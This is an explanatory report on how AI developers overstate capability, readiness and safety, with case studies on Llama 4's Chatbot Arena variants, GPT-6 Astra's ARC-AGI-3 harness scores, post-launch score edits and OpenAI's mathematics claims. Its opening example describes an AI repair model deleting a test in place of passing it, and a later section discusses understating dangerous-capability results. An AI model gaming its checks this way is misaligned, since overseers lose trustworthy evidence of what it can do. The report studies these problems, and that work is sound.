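# Overstated capability reports and internal self-criticism in AI developers

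## How overstated reports arise and what kinds of review exist

An overstated report claims more capability, readiness or safety than its authors' evidence supports. (Readiness is the ability of a unit, weapon or system to do its task now, under real conditions.) Armies, aircraft makers, space agencies and AI developers have all produced such reports, and few of the reports contain an outright lie. Organisations have set up many kinds of reviewer to catch them, and these reviewers have varied widely in how much they could see and do.

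Suppose a company has built an AI model that repairs faults in software. The test team runs it five times on a set of 100 faults, and it repairs 48 on average and 62 in its best run. The team reports both figures and warns that all the faults are short, that nobody has checked whether the repairs break anything else, and that in one run the model deleted a test instead of passing it. The team's manager had removed the long faults because the model did so badly on them. She reports the 62 to her director and leaves out the deleted test, which she expects the team to sort out soon. The director counts a fault as repaired once the program runs again, whereas the team had wanted an engineer to accept the repair, so the 62 becomes 71. He also leaves out the warning about short faults because it doesn't fit on his slide. The vice-president ticks the box on the release form for a review of side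 effects, although the review won't take place until next month, and the company tells customers that the model reliably repairs most software bugs.

### Six ways to inflate a report

Selective reporting occurs when a team publishes the best of several scores without saying how many there were. The published score then reflects luck as well as skill, and the share of luck grows with the number of tries. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues (2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants before launching Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by users' votes. If 27 equally good models get scores that are normally distributed around the same true value, the best score will be about two standard deviations above that value on average.

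What the trick is worth depends on how noisy each score is. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) puts the expected gain from 27 variants at 56 rating points in a sample of 4,676 matches, but at only 10 points once each model has about 3,500 human votes. So a lot of measurement per try takes most of the luck out. (Variants also differ in real quality, and picking the better one is perfectly fair if that is the one customers get.)

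Removing the long faults made the test conditions easier. AI developers can make conditions easier without changing the test itself. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare AI models. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes developers who pick training examples so close to the benchmark's own that the effect resembles memorisation. Developers can also change the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and prompts during a test.

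The director loosened the definition of success. The new definition might be defensible on its own, but the problem is that he reported the number under its old name. He also dropped a caveat, which probably takes less ill will than anything else in the story, since each reader further up has less time and more reports to read. Nobody at the top knows there was a condition about short faults.

The deleted test was a separate finding, and the manager knowingly withheld this bad news, which is different from dropping a caveat. The vice-president certified work that nobody had done, much as US Army officers have signed for mandatory training that their units had no time to hold.

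*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for signs that developers optimise for benchmarks or report them strategically, and found none that were statistically significant. It sorted benchmarks by whether any leading developer had published a score on them, estimated models' capability separately from each group, and compared the gap between the estimates with the gaps that random splits produce. The sorting is coarse, because one published score by one developer puts a benchmark in the suspect group, so the average could hide a small effect or one confined to a single developer. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that published scores as a whole are greatly inflated.

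### Targets that stop measuring

Two laws describe what happens to a measure when rewards depend on it. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that any statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once people use it for control. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will distort the process it is supposed to monitor.

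Most people know Goodhart's law as the slogan that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. The essay *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* traces that wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. It also points out that Goodhart helped draft the New Zealand law that began modern inflation targeting, so he is unlikely to have thought all targets useless.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. The simplest, which they call regressional, requires no bad behaviour. Suppose the measure is M = G + noise, where G is the goal. Selecting for high M selects for both high G and high noise, so G will predictably be smaller than M among the winners. This happens with any inexact measure, and it is why the best of five runs is partly luck. The extremal mechanism occurs when selection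 pushes into a region where the old relation between M and G no longer holds. In the causal mechanism, somebody acts on the measure in a way that breaks its link with the goal, like a teacher who raises grades without teaching anything. In the adversarial mechanism, which is the closest to Campbell's law, other people exploit the measure for goals of their own.

Campbell's clearest case came from schools in Texarkana, where contractors were paid according to how much their pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught pupils the answers to questions on the final test. When challenged after an outside evaluator uncovered the practice, they argued that the agreed goal was a better score on that test and that they had delivered one.

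### Bad news and those who would rather not hear it

People hold back bad news even when they have nothing to gain, so rewards don't explain everything. The psychologists Rosen and Tesser named this the MUM effect, for "keeping mum about undesirable messages". *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes their 1970 experiment. While a subject worked on a dummy task, an experimenter came in and announced that another participant, who was not there, should call home, in some sessions about good news and in others about bad. After the experimenters left, the other participant, actually an accomplice of the researchers, arrived. Of 36 subjects, 35 mentioned that there was a message. When the news was good, 82% said so, but when it was bad, only 26% did, even after the accomplice asked whether they knew anything else about the call.

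A 1972 follow-up varied who came back into the room. When it was a bystander, 85% of subjects told the whole story. When it was the person the message was for, all of them passed on good news but only half passed on bad news. So people seem willing to talk about bad news, except to the person it will hurt. In a company, that person is often the manager whose project has failed its test, and her colleagues may know before she does.

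Researchers disagree about why people hold back bad news. *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News* (Dibble, 2008) reports that earlier studies mostly pointed to fear of looking bad to the recipient. In Dibble's own experiments, the delay in sharing test scores grew steadily as the scores fell from high through average to low, so eagerness to share good news doesn't fully explain the difference. But in *It's More Than Self-Presentation* (Dibble, 2017), 309 students imagined having seen a close friend's exam result, and their reluctance to share it was associated mainly with fear of distressing the friend, and much less with fear of blame. People have also held back bad news from strangers they would never meet. For *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, researchers pretended to lose postcards in five European cities. In every city except Madrid, people returned more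 of the postcards with important messages when the news was favourable.

These experiments differ significantly from an organisation because none of them had a subordinate reporting to a boss. The closest is the one Head and colleagues ran themselves, in which students playing middle managers had to pass budget decisions down to their juniors. The students chose to deliver bad news face to face more often than by memo or telephone. They had been ordered to deliver it and could not stay silent, which suggests, but does not establish, that a clear duty to report can change how people behave.

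Superiors make matters worse when they prefer not to know about faults. A manager who learns of a fault has to fix it, delay the launch or conceal it, whereas one who hasn't heard can sign off in good faith. This preference need not reflect a general human wish to avoid bad news. The Association for Psychological Science's *GM and the Science of Burying Bad News* describes experiments with a sham personality test in which more than three-quarters of recipients wanted to hear the bad news first, while a slight majority of the people giving the news wanted to start with the good. However, those recipients had no launch date to protect, so their preferences may differ from a manager's.

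Campbell thought that sponsors of new programmes have to promise too much to get them started, so even a good programme falls short of what they promised, and they come to dread evaluation. He advised them to justify a programme by the seriousness of the problem and to admit doubt about the remedy. Critics answered that a leader who admits doubt will get a half-hearted effort from everyone else, and many executives still think so.

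### Lying, self-deception and honest error

The vice-president who ticked the box lied if he had read the text beside it, because a lie is an assertion the speaker believes to be false.

The manager is a harder case. She told herself that the deleted test was a glitch, and she would very likely have taken it more seriously had it made the model look better. People deceive themselves by checking only the evidence against what they want to believe. In one of Dibble's experiments, participants gave a friend or a stranger the result of a fake test, and they questioned whether the test was valid only when the score was low. Some of them may have been consoling the other person. Groups can deceive themselves too. Sociologists call it the normalisation of deviance when a group breaks its own rule so often without harm that it stops noticing the breach.

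A team that picks its best run and doesn't know about regressional selection, the tendency of the highest score to be partly luck, will overstate its model without lying or wishful thinking. It will then be puzzled when the next run scores lower.

The distinction matters for review because a competent colleague who repeats the test will catch an honest error, but it may take a search of the original records to expose a lie. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers. They write that auditors could rule out deception that matters only at the highest level, and they judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

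### Why AI developers gain from high scores and from low ones

High scores sell models. *The Benchmark Trap* calls benchmarks an important lever for marketing, since customers use them to decide which model to buy.

The same developer also tests whether its model could help somebody build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Developers have set limits for such capabilities and promised stricter safeguards once a model passes them. Safeguards take money and time, so a low score is convenient for the developer here. It is also easy to get, because testers can give the model a poor harness or few attempts, or stop looking for better prompts. These tests show only the least that a model can do. Understating a danger overstates safety, so it falls under the same definition as the inflated sales claim.

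The LessWrong post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argued that models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic often did well on tests of dangerous capabilities, and that the companies mostly didn't explain why such results meant the models were safe. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* records that these three companies and xAI later said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities, but that safeguards would prevent misuse. A developer that says this has less reason to want a low score on capability tests, but a new reason to exaggerate how well its safeguards work. Checking how well they work requires test results from both before and after the safeguards are added. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, found that most companies reported only one of the two.

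Brundage and colleagues describe the position as a structural conflict of interest: the company racing to release a model also decides when that model is too risky to release. They mention pressure on safety teams to narrow what they examine or to sign off early. (Several of these authors work for bodies that assess AI developers, such as METR and Apollo Research, and so have a stake in the remedy they propose. The conflict they describe is plain enough without them.)

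### Kinds of review

People use the names for reviewers loosely, and an organisation can call almost anything a red team. The table defines these names for the rest of the report.

| Kind of review | What it is | Whom it answers to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red team | A group told to attack a plan, system or argument in order to find its faults | Whoever ordered the attack |
| Devil's advocate | A person or unit appointed to argue against the prevailing view, whatever they believe | Usually the leaders who hold that view |
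| Independent test office | A body that tests or judges a product | Someone other than the people who build it |
| Technical authority | An engineer or office that owns the technical requirements and alone may grant exceptions to them | Ideally an engineering chain separate from the project's |
| Internal audit | Staff who check an organisation's own controls | The board, not the managers |
| Outside auditor | A separate body that verifies an organisation's claims and checks its practices against a standard | Its own management, though the audited firm often pays |
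| Embedded evaluator | An outside assessor who works inside an AI developer with some of the access an employee has | The assessor's own organisation |

A red team or a devil's advocate raises objections and someone else decides what to do about them, whereas a technical authority can itself refuse approval. For AI, Brundage and colleagues also distinguish verification, which checks whether a particular claim is true, from evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or organisation. They define an audit as doing both, with deep access to non-public information. In lighter reviews, government testers in Britain and the United States examined models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

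### Five questions to ask of any reviewer

Five questions are a better guide than a job title to how much good a reviewer can do. They apply to a pollution inspector as well as to an evaluator at an AI company.

1. What can the reviewers see? Most outside assessment of AI still rested on public information and public products when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026. From those, an outsider can seldom tell under what conditions a developer ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result.

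2. Who pays them, and who can dismiss them? An auditor whose client can hire a friendlier one next year has a reason to be friendly now. The proposed defences include disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping around, and a waiting period before anyone moves between auditor and audited.

3. Can they stop anything? Some reviewers can block a launch or withhold a certificate. Others can only advise, and then everything depends on whether the person they advise was willing to listen in the first place.

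4. Can they publish? Developers have had considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information. They may also ask for redaction, the removal of text or evidence from a published report. Some secrets are legitimate, since a full account of how a model could help with a weapon would itself help. One compromise gives the public a summary and the board (sometimes a regulator too) the whole text.

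5. Are they competent to judge? A reviewer with complete access who can't follow the evidence will end up certifying whatever the engineers say. This pulls against the second question, because the people who understand a new technology best have mostly learned it by working for the firms that make it, and many of them would like to work there again.

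## Benchmark scores at launch: Llama 4 and GPT-6 Astra

AI developers publish most of their benchmark scores on the day they launch a model, before many outsiders can check them. When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for Maverick, the larger of the two models it released. That score ranked second on the leaderboard, but it came from what Meta called an "experimental chat version", not the Maverick that people could download.

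Testers soon complained that Maverick did much worse elsewhere than on Chatbot Arena, according to the AI news site The Decoder (2025). The experimental version fell from second to fifth when LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, adjusted its ratings for the length and formatting of answers. LMArena then released more than 2,000 head-to-head comparisons, in which the experimental version gave longer and more heavily formatted answers, often with emoticons. LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised this model to please human voters. When LMArena put the standard Maverick through the same voting, it came 32nd.

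Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a different charge, that Meta had trained Llama 4 on benchmark test sets. "That's simply not true and we would never do that," he wrote, and he blamed the uneven results on services that were still setting the models up. He may well have been right about the test sets. A developer can tune a model for voters who like long, cheerful answers without seeing the questions in advance.

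In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit." The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* paraphrases him as adding that the team used different models for different benchmarks to inflate its scores. Later retellings tend to drop "a little bit". In the quote, LeCun doesn't say that Meta trained on test sets, and he said he had had almost no involvement with Meta's language models since the first Llama. His remark therefore supports the charge that Meta swapped models, which LMArena had already documented, but adds little to it.

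Llama 4's score of 1417 was probably a fair measurement of a model that the public could not download. Meta had labeled the model "experimental", and a careful reader could have asked what that meant.

Meta also advertised that Scout, the smaller model, could take in 10 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), but Scout did poorly on questions about much shorter texts. On a test of long-story comprehension by the company Fiction.live, Scout got 15.6% right at 120,000 tokens and Maverick 28.1%, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 90.6%.

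### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types in a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one of them or for a tie. Simply averaging each model's wins would reward models that happened to meet weak opponents. LMArena instead fits a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for estimating players' skill from the results of their matches. Each AI model gets a rating R, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

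P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

The fitting procedure finds the ratings that make the observed votes most likely. A 100-point lead means voters prefer the higher-rated model 64% of the time, and a 10-point lead means just over 51%.

The method assumes, among other things, that the votes behind each rating are a fair sample of the model's performance. Because they are only a sample, the rating has a margin of error. Against evenly matched opponents of known strength, and ignoring ties, the standard error after n votes is about 347/√n points, so reducing it to 10 points takes around 1,200 votes.

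### What 27 private tries are worth

Suppose a developer enters 27 equally good variants, and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest rating should then be about two standard errors, or 20 points, too high. The expected excess is 6 points with two variants, 15 with ten and 22 with fifty, so most of the gain comes from the first few tries. Collecting four times as many votes on every variant would halve the excess in each case.

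Real variants differ, and this changes the calculation more than one might expect. Let the variants' true ratings be normally distributed with a standard deviation of τ, and let σ be the standard error of each measurement. The best of 27 measured ratings then lies about 2√(τ² + σ²) above the variants' average, and a share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of that lead is real. With σ at 10 points:

| Spread of true ratings (τ) | Best score's lead over the average | Real part | Luck |
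| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| 20 | 45 | 36 | 9 |
| 30 | 63 | 57 | 6 |

So the more the variants differ, the less the winner's score overstates it. That is no defence for a developer who releases something else.

This also means luck can't explain much of the Llama 4 affair. Twenty points might account for a few places on the leaderboard, but the standard Maverick ranked 30 places below the experimental one.

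### The dispute between Cohere's researchers and LMArena

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, which found Meta's 27 private variants, came mainly from researchers at Cohere, a company whose own models compete on Chatbot Arena. They disclosed this and said they began investigating after noticing that the site showed one of their models to voters less often than rival models. They compiled records of 2 million matches and collected a random sample of matches between January and March 2025. Academic laboratories had no private variants in those months, while Google had 10 on the main leaderboard. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that handle images, for a total of 43.

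The researchers could not see the scores of other companies' private variants, so they can't say which one Meta picked or how many points that choice added. Instead, they simulated the effect of picking the best variant. In the body of the paper, 20 variants add about 50 points to the best score, but in the summary box, only 10 variants add about 100. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the original graph came from normal distributions with an arbitrary spread and was unrelated to Arena's votes. The paper now describes simulated matches with fitted ratings, so the 100-point figure is probably left over from an earlier draft. Even 50 points looks high for luck alone. To get that much from 20 equally good variants, the standard error would have to be about 27 points, which corresponds to fewer than 200 votes per variant. Either the simulated variants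 had very few votes or much of the gain came from real differences between them.

Cohere's researchers also tried it on the real site. Without telling LMArena, they entered two identical copies of one of their models, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. LMArena correctly replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped. If the margins of roughly ±20 points are the usual 95% intervals, chance alone will make two copies of the same model differ by about 11 points on average, so a gap of 17 is ordinary.

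But this supports Cohere's case as much as LMArena's. If four models can rank between two copies of the same model, their order on the leaderboard means very little, and a company with many entries can publish the one with the luckiest score.

LMArena's analysis put the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, not far from the 14 or so that the formula above gives. LMArena added that the boost fades to nothing as fresh votes come in. That is true in the long run, but the lucky early votes keep the score too high until enough new votes dilute them. LMArena had been announcing models after 2,000 votes, counted from the start of private testing. A variant that was 20 points too high after 1,200 votes would still be about 7.5 points too high after another 2,000.

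LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark such scores as "provisional" until the released model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. This is an improvement, though a developer can test 10 models and still get most of the benefit. The researchers had asked LMArena to go further by publishing every private result and limiting developers to perhaps three variants at a time.

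The two sides also disagreed about whether the private testing was secret. LMArena pointed out that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as the site had room for. It said it had helped Cohere test nine in 2025. It still promised to state explicitly that everyone may test several variants, which suggests that not everyone knew. It also said it had always published results only for publicly available models, which seems inconsistent with the experimental Maverick's second place.

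Developers who test private variants on Arena get users' prompts as well as scores. When Cohere's researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena answered that the experiment provides no evidence about human votes, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by an AI model. The researchers noted that ArenaHard's results correlate at 98.6% with Arena's. But a correlation across many models doesn't guarantee that training which raises one score will raise the other by a similar amount. The experiment shows that training on Arena prompts helps a model answer similar questions, but the size of the effect on the real leaderboard remains unknown.

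### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, claimed that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, and models score higher if they need few actions compared with human players. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that built the benchmark, ran Astra itself with two harnesses and six levels of reasoning effort, and published its results the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

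| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored much higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the standard harness at full effort. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run ($18,817 against $26,098).

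The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember during a game, which can take hundreds of actions. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and when the conversation grows too long, it uses compaction, summarising older material instead of cutting it off.

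OpenAI had made this point some weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It reported that its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to work out each game again after every action because the official harness discarded the model's reasoning. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

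ARC Prize used a plain harness so that different companies' models could be compared on the same terms, and because it thinks a truly general AI should be able to win these games using only its own notes. OpenAI's objection was also fair, because its customers can turn on the same two settings, and for them 99.9% is a better guide to what they will get than 62.7%. ARC Prize now reports both scores with clear labels, which seems right.

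OpenAI overstated Astra's result by comparing it with a Sol score from a different harness. Its table shows 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, a model from its competitor Anthropic. Astra's score comes from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that Astra ran in its own harness, but not that Sol didn't. It knew how much this affected the comparison, because it had published the tripling of Sol's score in July. If the same proportional gain carried over to the games in the hidden test set, Sol's 7.8% would rise to about 22%.

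*OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, gives the like-for-like comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large jump. TNW also admitted that its own launch coverage had compared 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the harness. It reported that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* described the adapter as inaccessible to rival developers, whereas TNW wrote that any developer can use the features behind it. TNW seems to be right about OpenAI's customers, since OpenAI recommends both settings to everyone who builds on its models, but a rival would need equivalent features for its own model.

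The 99.9% is also the best of six adapter runs, which average 98.3%, so reporting the maximum instead of the average added only 1.6 points. OpenAI disclosed that its scores are "the maximum at any effort".

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested at the launch that people might one day look back on Astra as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize, whose president had praised the model warmly in OpenAI's post, wrote that it was not claiming Astra is AGI. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most real-world situations lack.

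### The scores OpenAI changed after publication

Fortune first reported that OpenAI had altered its launch scores, and the story spread through sites such as TNW. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived snapshots of the launch post and found that scores on five benchmarks had changed within about three hours. Some then changed again. The last column below comes from a later copy of the post.

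| Score | First version | Changed to | Later copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, internal ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Astra, coding | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
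| Claude Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

Forlini also had a draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch, which listed Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%. That is ARC Prize's adapter score at maximum effort, so OpenAI probably just switched to a better score from the same table.

Four of the eight changes made Astra look better against other models and four made it look worse, although TNW thought they mostly favoured Astra. The largest change did favour it, by temporarily lowering the mathematics score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 by almost 10 points. That score stood at 83% when Forlini wrote and later returned to 87.8%. OpenAI reversed most of the changes, and the only ones left in the later copy are a gain of 0.2 points for Astra and gains of nearly 2 points for each of the two Claude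 models.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular run, and that it had made fixes to give its best estimate of the performance users could get. Noise of that size is plausible for FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. The percentages there all fit whole numbers of correct answers out of 41 almost exactly, so Fable 5.1's fall from 87.8% to 78% equals four problems. The Japanese edition of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the older Claude Fable 5 a score of 90.2%, while the English edition gives 87.8%, a difference of one problem.

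The explanation works less well for a rival's score. Forlini writes that such scores usually come from published leaderboards rather than OpenAI's own runs, in which case a new run at OpenAI would not have changed them. HealthBench Professional is an exception, because OpenAI says in its footnotes that it tested the Claude models on that benchmark itself.

Outsiders also can't judge the change in the hallucination rate. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that Astra's system card, the technical document that accompanies a model, didn't give the number of test items. If there were 100 items, rates of 4.2% and 2% would differ by about two answers and mean practically the same thing. With 5,000 items, they would differ by 110 answers, and someone should be able to explain the difference.

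OpenAI has given two explanations for Sol's score on ExploitBench, an internal test of whether a model can exploit recent flaws in a web browser. It first said that the 11.5% reflected a level of reasoning that customers can't buy, and that it might change the score back to 5.5%. The later copy does list 5.5%, but a footnote calls that figure an artifact of the test's 300-turn limit, which real customers would not face, and says that Sol reached 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits. Astra scored 39%, which is about seven times the 5.5% but only about 3.4 times the 11.5%, so readers who skip the footnote will see a larger gap between the models.

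Reuel and Hardy saw a possible case of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test under different conditions to raise the score. They said a company can do this quickly and that it helps with marketing. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the changes, because models, settings and graders are typically still changing in the last days before a launch. He proposed that companies report what has changed in a test whenever they revise its score. A short note of this kind would have answered most of these questions. OpenAI also gave changing explanations for temporarily taking the post down after first publishing it. It cited a software bug, then an internet outage, and finally a reason it said it could not disclose but which was unrelated to the scores.

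Every version of the launch post claims more than its own tables support. Its first line calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", yet OpenAI's table gives it 61.2 points on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind three Claude models, the best of which scores 65.7. The post also calls Astra the best model for software engineering to date, but in the tables Claude Fable 5 scores slightly higher on both versions of a coding benchmark called FrontierCode, as does Claude Opus 5 on Artificial Analysis's coding index. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these results. A few weeks later, it dropped the planned release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, according to Live Science.

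### Correcting the tests themselves

Grading errors can also make a score wrong. After the Llama 4 launch, Artificial Analysis found that its multiple-choice grader had been rejecting answers in the form "The best answer is A". Once the grader accepted them, the smaller model, Scout, rose from 36 to 43 on the Artificial Analysis index and Maverick rose from 49 to 50, according to The Decoder.

OpenAI found larger faults in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks from real software projects, and withdrew its earlier endorsement. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes the audit. An automated screen flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents examined each flagged task before a human researcher made the final decision, and 200 were judged flawed. Five experienced software developers reviewed the same tasks in parallel and judged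 249 flawed. The two reviews agreed on only 74% of cases, so the exact share of flawed tasks is uncertain, but both put it above a quarter.

Some tests inflated scores by accepting incomplete repairs. Others lowered scores by rejecting repairs that worked or by requiring things the task description never mentioned. In one case the description specified a single space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions failed.

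The best models' scores on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means about 587 solved tasks, but even by OpenAI's lower count of flawed tasks, only 531 tasks were sound. The leading model must have passed at least 56 flawed tasks by that count, and at least 105 by the developers' count. Lax tests or copying may account for some of these passes. Artificial Analysis had already removed SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June because some models had looked up the correct solution in a project's version history.

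OpenAI stood to gain if SWE-bench Pro was discredited. Its coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, had scored only 31 points on that benchmark, against 64 to 84 on other tests, and its total on Artificial Analysis's index rose from 65 to 76 after the benchmark was replaced. The audit still looks sound, because the five developers found more faults than OpenAI's own process did, and Artificial Analysis had acted first and for its own reason.

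OpenAI's table labels its FrontierMath Tier 4 scores "v2", so they may not be comparable with scores on an earlier version. When any mathematics benchmark has a wrong answer in its key, a model that solves the problem correctly is marked wrong. Such errors lower scores more as models improve.

Understated scores can also do harm, because OpenAI uses results from tests like SWE-bench Pro in safety assessments under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. If a grader rejects working code or a harness discards the model's reasoning after every move, the model can look too weak to need stronger safeguards.

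## OpenAI's claims of new mathematics, 2025 and 2026

Unlike a benchmark, an open problem in mathematics has no answer key, so when a company says its model has solved one, outsiders have to check that the proof is correct and that nobody had already published the result. OpenAI claimed many such solutions in 2025 and 2026. Its first big claim turned out to be for results that were already known, and some of the later solutions were incorrect.

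### The Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of mathematical problems. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began to catalogue them on a website. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, later counted 1,217 problems on the site, 652 of them unsolved.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted on X that GPT-5 "just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdös problems". The post is gone, but Olson (2025) quotes it in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Weil also claimed progress on eleven more problems, which he said had been open for decades, and other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.

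Bloom replied that OpenAI had badly misread his site. When he marked a problem "open", he meant that he personally didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers he had missed, so it had corrected entries in his list without proving anything new.

The phrase "found solutions" is ambiguous because it can mean either solving a problem or finding an existing proof. The Decoder writes that Sébastien Bubeck, one of the OpenAI researchers, knew what GPT-5 had contributed and used the phrase anyway. The phrase "previously unsolved" was unambiguously false. The researchers deleted most of their posts and admitted the mistake, which an email to Bloom beforehand would have prevented.

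GPT-5's literature search was useful because papers on an old problem may be scattered and use different terms for the same thing. The mathematician Terence Tao thinks such searches are the most immediate use of AI in his field. Olson's description, that the model scraped answers off the internet and passed them off as its own, seems too harsh on the model, because OpenAI's staff, not the model, presented the answers as new.

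### What a Lean proof guarantees

OpenAI's later announcements relied on Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs. Such a check is useful because correctness is hard to establish without expert review, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which covers its attempts at ten research-level problems.

Mathematicians normally write proofs in prose and skip steps that they expect a specialist to fill in. Formalising a proof in Lean means writing the definitions, the theorem and every step as code. A small program at the core of Lean, called the kernel, then checks that each step follows logically from the earlier ones. Lean flags any gap that an author leaves to fill later, and it can list every assumption on which a finished theorem depends. These checks don't require trust in the author, which is very useful when the author is an AI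 model.

Lean doesn't check whether the theorem in the code is the one in the headline. In Lean's natural numbers, which start at zero, 2 − 3 equals 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. Someone who forgets these conventions may write a statement that looks like a famous conjecture but is much easier to prove. A mistaken definition can also be one that nothing satisfies, which makes any claim about "all" such objects trivially true. A person who knows the subject has to read the definitions and the final statement. This takes far less time than reading the whole proof, but no computer can certify that the person did it well.

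Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes a 249-page document with a formal proof of each result. OpenAI said that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, a claim that could be wrong even if every proof is correct. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from the recent literature without properly citing them.

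Likewise, if OpenAI had formalised all ten Erdős solutions in 2025, each could have passed verification, and Weil's post would still have been false.

### Where the Navier–Stokes claim stands

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that such a flow can break down.

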